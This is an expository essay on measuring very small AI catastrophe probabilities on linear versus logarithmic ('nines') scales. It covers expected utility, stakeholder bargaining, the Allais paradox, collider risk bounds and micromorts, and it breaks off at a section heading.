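# Linear and Logarithmic Scales for Very Small Probabilities of Catastrophe

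## Safety guarantees, stakeholders and utility numbers

Whether an AI system is safe enough to deploy can depend on its *catastrophe probability*, r, the often very small probability that it causes a specified catastrophe over a stated period or number of uses. To weigh r against the system's benefits, people have to convert it into a measure of concern, commonly in one of two ways. On a *linear scale*, concern is proportional to r, so equal absolute reductions count equally. On a *log-risk scale*, the measure is minus the base-10 logarithm of r, so equal proportional reductions count equally. One unit on the log-risk scale is called a *nine* and corresponds to a tenfold reduction in r. A risk of one in a million is six nines, because the probability that the catastrophe does not happen is 0.999999.

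Take three imaginary systems that do the same job with different degrees of caution.

| System | Catastrophe probability (r) | Probability of no catastrophe | Nines | Share of the attainable benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 | 3 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 6 | 0.95 |
| C | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.999999999 | 9 | 0.70 |

Both scales rank the systems in the same order of safety, but they differ on the size of the steps between them. Moving from B to C raises the probability of safety by 0.000000999, which is negligible on a linear scale unless the catastrophe is enormous. On the log-risk scale, that move is worth three nines, the same as the move from A to B, even though moving from A to B removes a thousand times as much probability. C also gives up a quarter of the attainable benefit relative to B. A stakeholder who thinks in probabilities may consider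 that a terrible trade, while one who thinks in nines may insist on it, even if they agree on all the facts.

### Where the small numbers come from

Numbers like these have a specific use in *guaranteed safe AI*, a family of approaches that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues define and defend in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They criticise current practice because testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. They point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper proposes that developers instead equip a system with a quantitative guarantee, built from three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what the modellers are unsure of. A *safety specification* formally states which effects are acceptable, and with what probability.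 A *verifier* produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover other vehicles, weather and pedestrian behaviour, and the specification would be a ranked book of driving rules.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system always meets the specification. More often, the guarantee would be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that bound that improves with more computing time. A verifier might certify that r for system B is at most one in a million. This claim is about B as the world model describes it.

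*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives one way to compute such a bound. The method treats harm as a yes-or-no event and considers many rival theories of the world, each with a probability given the data so far. For a proposed action, it multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm that the theory implies, then picks the theory with the highest product. This theory is pessimistic but not far-fetched, and the probability of harm it implies serves as the bound, which itself holds only with some probability. A verifier can then reject any action whose bound exceeds an acceptable level.

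Someone still has to choose the acceptable level of risk. If it is set at one in a million, B and C pass and A fails, but the threshold gives no reason to prefer C to B. The choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale matters before verification, when people argue about where to set the threshold, and afterward, when they choose among the systems that pass. It does not affect the verifier's result once the threshold is set.

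Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed safe system requires the specification to encode "societal risk criteria", which collective deliberation should ideally determine. Dalrymple took the idea to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research, where he ran a £59 million programme. ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (October 2024) offered £3.4 million for work on the social side of the problem, including "quantitative bargaining solutions" for stakeholders whose goals, risk tolerances and preferences are irreconcilable. The programme has since changed focus. Its new director, Nora Ammann, put verification tools and cybersecurity first in a revised statement of its aims, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), but kept bargaining over risk among the open problems.

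### What kind of number a utility is

A quantitative bargain needs a number from each party, usually a *von Neumann–Morgenstern utility*. This utility assigns a number to each outcome so that a person with consistent preferences ranks gambles by their expected value, the average of the numbers weighted by the probabilities. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) describe such a utility as linear in probabilities, which follows from the consistency conditions.

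Utility numbers come from choices between gambles. Suppose a hospital director's best outcome is an excellent diagnostic system, with utility 1, and her worst is no system, with utility 0. If she is indifferent between a mediocre system for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the excellent system and a 30% chance of none, the mediocre system has a utility of 0.7 for her. The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary, like the numbers a thermometer scale assigns to the freezing and boiling points of water. Multiplying all her utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, would not change her choices between gambles, so a·u + b describes the same preferences as u whenever a is positive.

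Only changes to the zero point or unit of a utility scale are sure to preserve the preferences it represents. Taking logarithms can change them. Suppose someone's utilities for three outcomes are 1, 20 and 100. A coin toss between the best and worst outcomes has an expected utility of 50.5, so she prefers it to a certain 20. If we replace her utilities with their base-10 logarithms, they become 0, 1.3 and 2. The toss now has an expected utility of 1, less than the 1.3 of the certain outcome, so she should refuse it. The three outcomes are still in the same order, but the new utilities describe a more cautious person.

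Systems A, B and C are each a gamble between catastrophe and ordinary operation. A stakeholder who uses expected utility assigns utilities to those two outcomes and uses r only to weight them, so she does not separately choose a scale for r. If she instead uses each system's number of nines as its utility, she changes her preferences, even if she doesn't mean to.

The error can be large even with fairly ordinary probabilities. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) describes a developer who can send each conversation to one of two versions of a chatbot. The cautious version gives a harmful reply to 0.1% of risky prompts and refuses 15% of harmless requests; the permissive version has rates of 0.9% and 3%. If the developer sends 55% of conversations to the cautious version, the combined rates are 0.46% and 9.6%. This satisfies both a safety team with a limit of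 0.5% on harmful replies and a customer with a limit of 10% on refusals, though neither version alone would. The combined rates are weighted averages, and this calculation is exact for average rates of harm.

Now do the same calculation in nines. The cautious version has 3 nines on harmful replies and the permissive one about 2.05. Their weighted average is 2.57 nines, which corresponds to a harmful-reply rate of 0.27%. Teh and Goldberg go on to add a regulator with a cap of 0.3%. A regulator who averaged nines would approve the mixture, when its true rate is half as high again as the cap. (Averaged correctly, the cap requires at least 75% of conversations to go to the cautious version, and the customer's limit allows at most seven-twelfths, so no mixture satisfies everybody.)

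This mistake is easy to make because the literature is often loose about what stakeholders' numbers represent. Choo and colleagues let each stakeholder rate deployments on their own measure, which can be read as "a utility, a safety score, or an inverted risk score". They then average that measure over a random mixture of deployments. This averaging is valid for 1 − r and for any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, but not for a safety score in nines, even though nines are a natural way for safety engineers to report risk.

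### What a bargain does with the numbers

Two definitions from bargaining theory are enough to see why this matters. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if the bargain fails. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the option that maximises the product of the parties' utility gains over the disagreement point. With two parties whose utilities are u₁ and u₂, and who would get d₁ and d₂ without a deal, it picks the option with the largest value of

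(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

among those that leave neither party worse off than no deal.

The disagreement point is what would actually happen if talks over A, B and C collapsed, and it is easy to get wrong. Perhaps nobody would deploy anything, or the developer would release A regardless. Choo and colleagues note that people often judge a proposal against the system already in use, and Teh and Goldberg add that keeping the current system is itself an option with its own risks.

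The option chosen by the product formula does not depend on the arbitrary zero point and unit of a utility scale. If one party adds a constant to all her numbers, the constant cancels in the subtraction. If she multiplies them all by ten, every product grows tenfold and the same option wins. Taking a logarithm, however, can change which option wins. If one party submits a score in nines and the other a true utility, the formula still returns an answer, but that answer no longer follows from the first party's choices between gambles.

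Other ways of combining opinions use less of the information in the numbers, so they are less affected when the numbers are of the wrong kind. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask each person for a utility for every option and a threshold below which an option is unacceptable. One of their rules lets a group block an option if its members all find it unacceptable and all rank enough of the same alternatives above it, with smaller groups needing to agree on more alternatives. If the options are A, B and C, any group larger than a third of the voters can block A, provided that all its members find A unacceptable and prefer both B and C. The rule depends only on rankings and thresholds, so taking logarithms of a person's utilities and threshold would not change the result. This only partly solves the problem, because whether the person ranks C above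 B still depends on how she weighs a millionth of a probability against a quarter of the benefit.

All of these numbers are also limited as measures of how strongly people feel. Teh and Goldberg show that multiplying a stakeholder's scores and threshold by the same factor leaves all her accept-or-reject answers unchanged but alters the raw amount by which a proposal falls short of her threshold, so raw shortfalls cannot be compared between people. They propose dividing each shortfall by a measure of how widely that person's scores vary, which makes the figures comparable by convention. A patient whose life is at risk and a customer facing slow service would still get the same figure if their scores had the same pattern. The Nash solution has the same limitation, since it too ignores the size of a party's units. But the proportions within one person's utilities do matter, specifically how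 bad the catastrophe is for her compared with the benefits on offer. That ratio is the *stake*, written L, and its unit is the whole attainable benefit. A stake of 1,000 means that the catastrophe would be as bad for her as losing the full benefit 1,000 times.

### Display, effort and concern

Much of the argument over linear and logarithmic scales runs together three questions that can have different answers.

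Very small risks are easier to display on a logarithmic scale. If a linear chart showed r for the three systems as bars, and the bar for A were a metre high, the bar for B would be a millimetre high and the bar for C a thousandth of a millimetre, which is too small to read. Nines solve this problem, as magnitudes do for earthquakes. People who use the magnitude scale do not infer that a magnitude 6 earthquake is only a fifth worse than a magnitude 5. For larger risks, either scale works. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, against fewer than 0.4% per decade once the theory had matured. That is a fall of nearly 25 percentage points or a gain of about 1.8 nines, and both figures are informative.

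There is a good case for measuring the effort of reducing a risk on a logarithmic scale. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components that fail independently. If each fails at most once in a thousand uses, both fail together at most once in a million. The probabilities multiply, so the nines add, and three from each safeguard make six. Counting nines is therefore something like counting the safeguards to build, though the sum is only as reliable as the assumption of independence. Some nines can still require giving up more benefit than others. Going from A to B gives up 0.05 of the benefit, or about 0.017 per nine, while going from B to C gives up 0.25, or about 0.083 per nine, five times as much.

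The cost of three more nines does not measure their value. Two people can agree on the chart and the engineering budget but disagree about C, because one has a far larger stake in avoiding the catastrophe. A developer with limited liability might put L in the hundreds, while a member of the public would put it in the millions. A utility has to reflect that difference, and it can do so without any logarithm of r.

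## The linear scale: harm weighted by its probability

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that a stakeholder who chooses consistently between gambles has a linear scale for r, even if she has never thought about scales. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the steps show where the linearity comes from.

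The theorem assumes that a person can rank any two gambles and that her rankings never run in a circle. It also assumes *continuity*, which says that if she prefers a good outcome to a middling one and the middling one to a bad one, then some gamble between good and bad is better than the middling outcome and another is worse. The *independence axiom* says that if she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third gamble. Finally, under the *reduction of compound gambles*, she treats a gamble whose prizes are gambles as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall probabilities. Li does not list this as an axiom because it is part of the definition of a mixture. For example, a 60% chance of a gamble that pays out with probability 0.7, plus a 40% chance of one that pays out with probability 0.2, is by definition a gamble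 that pays out with probability 0.5.

Now apply these conditions to system C, which delivers 0.70 of the attainable benefit. Call the full benefit without catastrophe the best outcome and the catastrophe the worst. By continuity, there is exactly one probability, α, at which the stakeholder is indifferent between ordinary operation of C and a gamble with an α chance of the best outcome and a 1 − α chance of the worst. System C gives her ordinary operation with probability 1 − r and the catastrophe with probability r. Independence lets her replace ordinary operation with the gamble she finds equally good. Reduction then lets her multiply the probabilities, so C is equivalent to a single gamble with a (1 − r) × α chance of the best outcome and the worst outcome otherwise. She prefers whichever gamble has the greater chance of the best outcome, so she can rank every system by

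(1 − r) × α = α − αr

For a fixed level of benefit, this is a straight line in r.

A billion equally likely tickets can represent the possible outcomes, with red tickets for catastrophe and white tickets for no catastrophe. System A has a million red tickets, B has a thousand and C has one. Independence implies that turning one red ticket white is worth the same however many others are red, so turning the last one white is worth no more than turning the millionth. Anyone who counts nines as utility has to deny this, since going from two red tickets to one gains about 0.3 nines, while going from a million to 999,999 gains less than a millionth of a nine.

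### Testing independence

Independence is the most disputed of these conditions. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais challenged it with two pairs of options. They are easiest to compare as draws from 100 tickets, with prizes in millions of francs.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First pair, risky | 0 | 500 | 100 |
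| Second pair, safe | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second pair, risky | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option she picks. On the other eleven tickets, both pairs offer the same choice. Independence therefore requires anyone who takes the safe option in the first pair to take it in the second. But many people take the safe option in the first pair and the risky one in the second, apparently because they value being certain to win something.

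How many people do this depends on the prizes and on how the experimenter presents the gambles. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments and concluded that the effect is fragile. It appears most often with huge hypothetical prizes. In one of these experiments, published by Conlisk in 1989, 44% of 236 people made Allais's pair of choices. When Conlisk presented the gambles in compound form, only 11% of 212 people did so, and 17% broke the axiom in the opposite direction. In his pilot with small real prizes, 90% of 49 people chose consistently. People seem to follow independence more often when the structure it refers to is easy to see, though presenting the gambles in stages may also steer them towards it.

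Experiments cannot settle whether a reasonable person *should* obey the axiom, which was Allais's own question. Defenders of the axiom often answer by splitting the choice into stages, as in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*. Suppose the chooser first learns whether her ticket is among numbers 12 to 100. If it isn't, she then chooses between a certain 100 million and ten chances in eleven of 500 million. Someone with Allais's preferences planned to take the certain money in the first pair and to gamble in the second, but she now faces the same choice in both. Whichever option she prefers, she abandons one of her plans, and beforehand she might have paid somebody to stop her. If she sticks to both plans instead, in one of the two cases she has to take an option she no longer prefers.

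The Big Questions' *Another Rationality Test* (2011) gives a version with death as the bad outcome, based on ideas from the economist Richard Zeckhauser and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Someone forces you to play Russian roulette with a six-shooter. How much would you pay to remove both bullets if it holds two, and how much to remove one bullet if it holds four? Most people would pay more to empty the gun. Under expected utility, the two prices should be equal if money is worthless to you once you are dead. A forum post, *Zeckhauser's roulette*, spells out this assumption. Removing both of two bullets raises the chance of survival from 4/6 to 1, and removing one of four raises it from 2/6 to 3/6. Both multiply the chance by 1.5, so in each case the most you should pay is the amount that would make surviving without that money two-thirds as good as surviving with it.

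This is consistent with a linear scale, because emptying the gun removes twice as much probability of death but the payment also costs twice as much in expectation. You are certain to live with less money if you empty the gun, but you have only a half chance of doing so if you leave three bullets in. With risks of one in a thousand or less, this complication is negligible because the stakeholder will almost certainly be alive to bear the burden of caution. The obvious appeal of an empty gun doesn't apply either, since none of systems A, B and C eliminates the risk.

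### The stake sets the slope

Linear concern can be very strong concern. What matters is the slope of the line, and the slope is the stake L. Put the utility of having no system at 0 and that of the full benefit at 1. If a system delivers a share b of the benefit, its expected utility is

b − L × r

(This treats the catastrophe as a loss on top of whatever benefit the system delivers. If the catastrophe also wipes out the benefit, the formula should subtract a further b × r, which is at most 0.001 for our three systems.)

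B delivers 0.05 less benefit than A, and its probability of catastrophe is 0.000999 lower. B is therefore the better choice when 0.000999 × L exceeds 0.05, or when L is above about 50. C gives up a further 0.25 of the benefit to lower the probability by only another 0.000000999, so it beats B when L is above about 250,000. The second threshold is 5,000 times the first because moving from B to C gives up five times as much benefit as moving from A to B and removes a thousandth as much probability.

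| Stake (L) | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.70 | A |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.949 | 0.70 | B |
| 1,000,000 | −999 | −0.05 | 0.699 | C |

The developer with limited liability, whose stake was in the hundreds, wants B. The member of the public, whose stake was in the millions, wants C and would rather have no system than B. They disagree sharply about three extra nines even though both treat probability linearly.

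The same formula gives the highest risk a stakeholder should tolerate for a given benefit. A system is better than nothing only if r is below b/L. For someone with a stake of a million, a system with the full benefit must have a risk below one in a million, and C would still be worth having at seven in ten million. So a linear scale can produce an extremely strict safety threshold, but it can't make each further nine equally valuable. Past some point, the remaining expected harm is small compared with a quarter of the benefit, and a stakeholder should no longer give up that much for more safety.

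### Asking someone for her stake

Because so much depends on L, the parties to a bargain need a way to find it. Based on the theorem, they can use the *standard gamble*, the method that gave the hospital director's mediocre system a utility of 0.7. An interviewer asks a stakeholder to imagine a system that delivers the full benefit, then raises its catastrophe probability until she is indifferent between the system and nothing. If she becomes indifferent at probability q, then 1 − L × q = 0, so her stake L is 1/q.

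The arithmetic is easy, but stakeholders will find the question very hard to answer. A stakeholder with a stake of 200,000 should choose B, and one with a stake of 300,000 should choose C. To choose between them, she has to know whether she would stop at one chance in 200,000 or one in 300,000, and hardly anyone has a feel for that difference. An interviewer could break the question into easier steps, say by comparing the catastrophe with a serious accident, the serious accident with a minor one, and the minor accident with losing the system. Each comparison would then involve odds that people can imagine, such as one in fifty. But the interviewer has to multiply the three answers together, and if each is too high by a factor of two, the final stake is too high by a factor of eight.

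Asking people directly about a small chance of death can produce values far above the usual estimates. *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (Blasco and Chichilnisky, 2018) describes a 1998 experiment in which Olivier Chanel asked people to imagine being offered $220,000 to swallow one of a billion identical pills, one of them deadly. About half refused. If the value of money is linear, a person who refuses values her life at more than $220 trillion. The usual estimates run from $1.7 million to $7 million, and even at $7 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death should cost less than a cent. Measured against the $220,000 benefit, L is between about 8 and 32 on the usual estimates, but above a billion for someone who refuses.

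The way people value extra money may explain part of the gap. Blasco and Chichilnisky show that some refusals fit an ordinary value of life if extra wealth quickly loses its value, so that $220,000 adds little to the value of being alive. A person with that utility function would still pay a reasonable $149.98 for a coin toss between $100 and $200. But the function cannot explain the subjects who said they would refuse at any odds. *The influence of fear in decisions* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2009) attributes some of the answers to fear, which made people focus too much on the catastrophe. A negotiator who used such an answer as L in the formula would be treating a moment of fright as a considered judgement, and would conclude that having no system is better than any of the three, even C.

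### Expected deaths at a particle collider

When the catastrophe is mass death, the linear scale can also be read as a scale of expected deaths. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. Multiplying that number by r gives the expected number of deaths, which is 8 million for A, 8,000 for B and 8 for C. The step from B to C lowers the probability by less than a millionth, but it reduces expected deaths by 7,992, which few people would consider negligible.

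The physicist Adrian Kent used this calculation against the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people had speculated that the collider's experiments might create a "killer strangelet", a particle of hypothetical matter that would convert the Earth into more of the same. Two groups of physicists argued on theoretical grounds that this was almost certainly impossible. Cosmic rays produce similar collisions in nature, yet the Moon has survived and stars do not explode unusually often, and the groups used this evidence to derive upper bounds on the probability of disaster. One group's main bound was two in a hundred million over the collider's ten-year life, which it called "safe and stringent".

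Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which he first circulated in 2000, multiplied that bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious bound, one in 100,000, gave 60,000. Kent stressed that these figures are bounds and not estimates, and that the true risk may well be zero. But if a bound is supposed to be reassuring on its own, he argued, we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound allows. The collider would never have received permission if it were certain to kill 120 people. (Whether the physicists had derived their bounds correctly is a further problem.)

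Alvaro de Rujula, who led a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The resulting figure of 120 deaths can seem absurd because the actual toll would be either everyone or no one. Kent argues that the gamble is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. People are generally averse to risk, so a gamble is usually worth no more to them than the average value of its outcomes. He also holds that the deaths of N people are at least N times as bad as the death of one.

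Kent's argument fits expected utility if a person's extra aversion to the death of everyone is counted in L. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility already incorporates her attitude to risk, so she values a gamble at exactly the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. Her extra aversion therefore has to appear in how bad she considers everyone's death to be, which means a larger L and a line that is steeper but still straight. Kent gives a reason for the steeper slope when he asks whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die. Anyone who says yes puts a high value on the future people who would never live, and so sets L well above the number of people now alive.

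His comparison also suggests a way to find L without asking about tiny odds. He guesses that most people would accept at most ten or so certain deaths for the sake of the collider. If ten deaths balance the benefits and deaths simply add up, then six billion deaths amount to a stake of 600 million, and the highest acceptable risk is about 1.7 in a billion. The physicists' main bound was twelve times higher. This method replaces an unfamiliar question about probabilities with a more familiar, though unpleasant, question about lives. But it assumes that deaths simply add up, which people who care about the survival of humanity will reject as too weak.

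Kent then tried to be consistent with existing policy. British guidelines on nuclear waste called for efforts to reduce certain risks below one in a million per year, where the event would typically kill fewer than ten people. Scaling this from about five deaths to the whole population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If we also count future generations, which he put at roughly 10¹⁷ lives over the remaining lifetime of the Earth, the limit falls to about 10⁻²² per year. System C's probability of one in a billion would far exceed both limits if it were annual.

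Kent discusses several reasonable objections to limits this strict. One is that a limit ignoring benefits will always be too cautious. He accepts that a cost-benefit analysis might justify a looser limit, but it would show only that the risk is worth taking, whereas the public had heard that it was negligible. Other critics said that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, which Kent puts at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ per year. He found this unconvincing, because an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. The objection about benefits seems stronger. On the linear scale, the acceptable value of r depends on both the benefit and the stake, so a limit borrowed from nuclear waste reflects the benefits and stakes of nuclear waste.

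### Does expected utility ignore rare catastrophes?

Kent thinks people underestimate catastrophes because they don't multiply the harm by its probability. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky blames the multiplication itself. In *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks* (2000), she claims to prove that expected utility is "insensitive to small-probability events".

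Her proof supposes that a person prefers one gamble to another, with a gap of δ between their expected utilities, and that every outcome has a utility between −K and K. (Decision theorists often impose such a limit to keep expected utilities finite; stakes without a limit lead to fanaticism.) Now suppose the outcomes of both gambles change, as drastically as that range allows, on an event with a probability below δ/(6K). No outcome can change by more than 2K, so neither expected utility can change by more than δ/3, which is too little to close the gap and reverse the preference. Therefore, for any two gambles that a person does not find equally good, there is some probability so small that changing the outcomes on any less probable event would not alter which gamble the person prefers.

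Chichilnisky finds this unacceptable and proposes three axioms of her own. The ranking of gambles must be linear and continuous in the utilities of their outcomes. It must be sensitive to rare events, which rules out ordinary expected utility. And it must be sensitive to frequent events, so that it does not consist of worrying about rare disasters and nothing else. She proves that any ranking that satisfies all three has the form

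λ × (expected utility) + (1 − λ) × (extra term)

where λ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The extra term puts all its weight on events of vanishingly small probability. In her simplest example, the possible states of the world form an endless list, with ever less probability further along it, and the extra term is the utility that outcomes approach far down the list. For more general gambles, as Chichilnisky (2009), in *The topology of fear*, explains, constructing such a term requires the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees that certain mathematical objects exist without providing a way to write them down.

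In a later paper, Chichilnisky traces the disagreement to a condition that the economist Kenneth Arrow called monotone continuity. Arrow illustrated it with a choice between nothing and one cent combined with a small chance of death. His condition requires a person to prefer the cent if the chance of death is small enough, which he admitted might sound outrageous at first. Chichilnisky replies that no chance of death is worth taking for a cent, although some chance might be worth taking for a billion dollars or a cure for cancer. Her answer appeals to common sense, but so does Arrow's, since people accept some risk of death when they cross the road to save a few cents.

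The usual defence of expected utility starts from the formula in Chichilnisky's own proof. The threshold δ/6K falls as K rises, so the worse the worst outcome is, the smaller the probabilities that a person can ignore. Take a stakeholder with L = 10 who is comparing B with C. The gap between them is 0.25 and K is 10, so nothing with a probability below about 0.004 can change her choice. She ignores catastrophes at one in a million only because nothing that could happen to her is worse than losing the benefit ten times over. For a stakeholder with L = 1,000,000, the gap is about 0.75 and the threshold falls to roughly one in eight million. The risk from B is well above that, and it makes her choose C. A large enough finite stake therefore gives as much sensitivity as anyone could want at any particular probability, but it cannot make a catastrophe matter at every probability, however small.

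Chichilnisky's extra term makes a catastrophe matter at every probability, but it doesn't help us choose among A, B and C. When Blasco and Chichilnisky apply the new criterion to the pill experiment, the extra term is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of pills. The value of the offer is still a straight line in the probability of death, with a fixed penalty because death is possible at all. If we applied the criterion to our systems in the same way, the penalty would be the same for all three and would cancel out when we compared them. B would still beat A at a stake of about 50, and C would still beat B at about 250,000.

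The penalty affects only the comparison with having no system, but there it can outweigh a system's benefit. With a stake of 1,000 and 0.1% of the weight on the extra term, the penalty is 1, which is more than the benefit of C. The stakeholder would therefore choose no system over C. Reducing C's catastrophe probability to 10⁻³⁰ would not change this, because the penalty does not shrink with the probability.

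Expected utility theory already covers some of Chichilnisky's practical examples. She describes an electricity company that wants to maximise the expected amount of power it delivers while minimising the probability of a blackout. If the company does this by subtracting a penalty proportional to that probability, it is maximising expected utility, and the penalty reflects part of what it would lose in a blackout.

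## The log-risk scale, and what happens when it is used as a utility

On a linear scale, the three nines between A and B count a thousand times as much as the three between B and C. To make the two steps count equally, one has to measure a risk by its order of magnitude. David Ritchie of the American physics laboratory Fermilab recommended this for talking to the public in *The Improbability Scale* (2005), which scores an event by minus the base-10 logarithm of its probability. The chance that tomorrow is your birthday scores 2.6, and the chance that lightning strikes you within a year scores 5.4. Scores of independent events add, so a lightning strike on your birthday scores about 8.0. Winning the Powerball jackpot, at 8.1, is slightly less likely.

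In *Nines of safety*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2021) applied the same formula to the risk of a very bad outcome. He borrowed the unit from descriptions of service reliability and material purity. He objects to percentages because a 98% survival rate is very good in some contexts and terrible in others, whereas nines are used only to measure the probability of avoiding something awful. Tao allows fractions, so halving a risk adds 0.3 nines, and one round of Russian roulette has 0.8. He rounds to the nearest tenth because people rarely know the probabilities more precisely than that. A medical paper, *Risk language and dialects*, argues that whole numbers are often enough, since many measurements of risk are accurate only to an order of magnitude and extra digits would suggest false precision.

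### Nines, log-odds and the logarithm of safety

Some writers prefer *log-odds*. The odds of safety are the probability of no catastrophe divided by the probability of catastrophe, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = log₁₀((1 − r)/r) = nines + log₁₀(1 − r)

When r is small, 1 − r is almost 1 and its logarithm is almost zero, so log-odds and nines are nearly equal. Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, uses log-odds to compare how much safety different fields require, and gives a 0.9999 probability of safety a value of about 4, which is also its number of nines. The two measures differ noticeably only when catastrophe is a serious possibility. Log-odds are zero at even odds and negative when catastrophe is more likely than not, whereas nines never fall below zero.

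| Catastrophe probability (r) | Nines | Log-odds of safety | Logarithm of the probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.301 | 0 | −0.301 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.954 | −0.046 |
| 1 in 1,000 (A) | 3 | 2.9996 | −0.000435 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (B) | 6 | 5.9999996 | −0.000000434 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 (C) | 9 | 8.9999999996 | −0.000000000434 |

The last column shows log₁₀(1 − r), the logarithm of the probability of *safety*, and is easy to confuse with the others. For small r it is about −0.43 × r, so this scale is almost linear in r, and the step from A to B is a thousand times as large as the step from B to C. If a negotiator says she works with log probabilities, the others need to ask whether she means the probability of catastrophe or of safety.

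### Layers multiply and hazards add

Logarithms suit safety engineering because engineers protect against a hazard in layers. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from a US health agency, illustrates this with surgery on the wrong side of the body. The safeguards are a convention for marking left and right on scans, the surgeon's signature on the correct site when she first meets the patient, and a check of that mark in the operating room. Each safeguard is like a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an error causes the accident only if it gets through every slice. As with redundant components, the nines of independent layers add, so three layers with two nines each give six nines.

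Tao uses the same rule for Covid precautions. On his rough 2021 figures, constant mask-wearing and strict distancing each cut transmission by a factor of five, or 0.7 nines, and a vaccine added about one nine. If the three work independently, together they provide 2.4 nines, a 250-fold reduction. He concludes that the right question about a precaution is "How many extra nines of safety does it add?"

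The nines can be added even if the layers aren't independent, as long as each layer's nines describe how well it works *once the earlier layers have failed*. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (Howes, 2020) discusses a model of human extinction with this structure. The model multiplies together the probability that a disaster starts, the probability that it spreads if it starts, and the probability that it threatens everyone if it spreads. To see why the condition matters, suppose that two safeguards each fail once in a thousand uses, and that a tenth of those failures come from power cuts that disable both. Each safeguard has three nines on its own. But when the first has failed, the second fails about one time in ten, so it adds only one nine and the total is four instead of six.

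Separate hazards combine differently. A catastrophe that could come from a software fault *or* from sabotage happens if either of them gets through. To stay safe, the operator has to avoid both, so the probabilities of safety multiply. For small risks this means that the probabilities of catastrophe very nearly add. Howes writes down a fuller model with several independent sources of risk, each behind its own layers, in which the total probability is

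1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

where each p is itself a product of layers. Nines therefore add across the layers that guard against one hazard, and r adds across hazards.

### The micromort

The *micromort*, a one-in-a-million chance of death, is a convenient unit for adding up hazards. The decision analyst Ronald Howard explained it in a 1980 paper that was included in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis* (Howard, 1989) adds the *microprobability*, a one-in-a-million chance of any specified outcome, such as blindness. *Understanding uncertainty* (Spiegelhalter and Pearson, 2010) presents the micromort as a "friendly" unit of deadly risk. Like nines, the micromort removes the awkward zeros, but it does so with a small unit on a linear scale. If the catastrophe is a user's own death, A exposes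 her to 1,000 micromorts, B to one and C to a thousandth of one.

Howard's 1980 paper also puts a price on a micromort. Howard uses expected utility to model how a 25-year-old man who spends $20,000 a year weighs money, length of life and risk. The man would accept a one-in-a-million chance of death for $2.43, and a one-in-10,000 chance for $243. The amount he demands is roughly proportional to the risk up to about one in a hundred, then rises faster. Above 10.3% no sum would be enough, so he would never play Russian roulette for money. This happens because extra wealth can add only so much to his utility, while the expected utility he loses by taking the risk stays proportional to the chance of death.

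Measured in nines, by contrast, a rise in risk from one in 1,000 to one in ten is the same size as a rise from one in a billion to one in ten million, because each removes two nines. Howard's young man would demand a fortune to accept the first rise and about 24 cents to accept the second.

### Putting a price on a nine

To use nines in a bargain, a stakeholder has to trade them against benefits. Suppose she gives each nine a fixed value k, in units of the whole attainable benefit, and submits

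b + k × nines

as her utility, where b is the share of the benefit that the system delivers. With k = 0.05, A and C both score 1.15 and B scores 1.25. She likes B best and is indifferent between A and C. None of this looks strange so far, and someone with a linear scale and a stake of 300 would rank the three systems in exactly the same way. The trouble starts when she uses her numbers for anything beyond this ranking.

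### A coin toss between a safe system and a dangerous one

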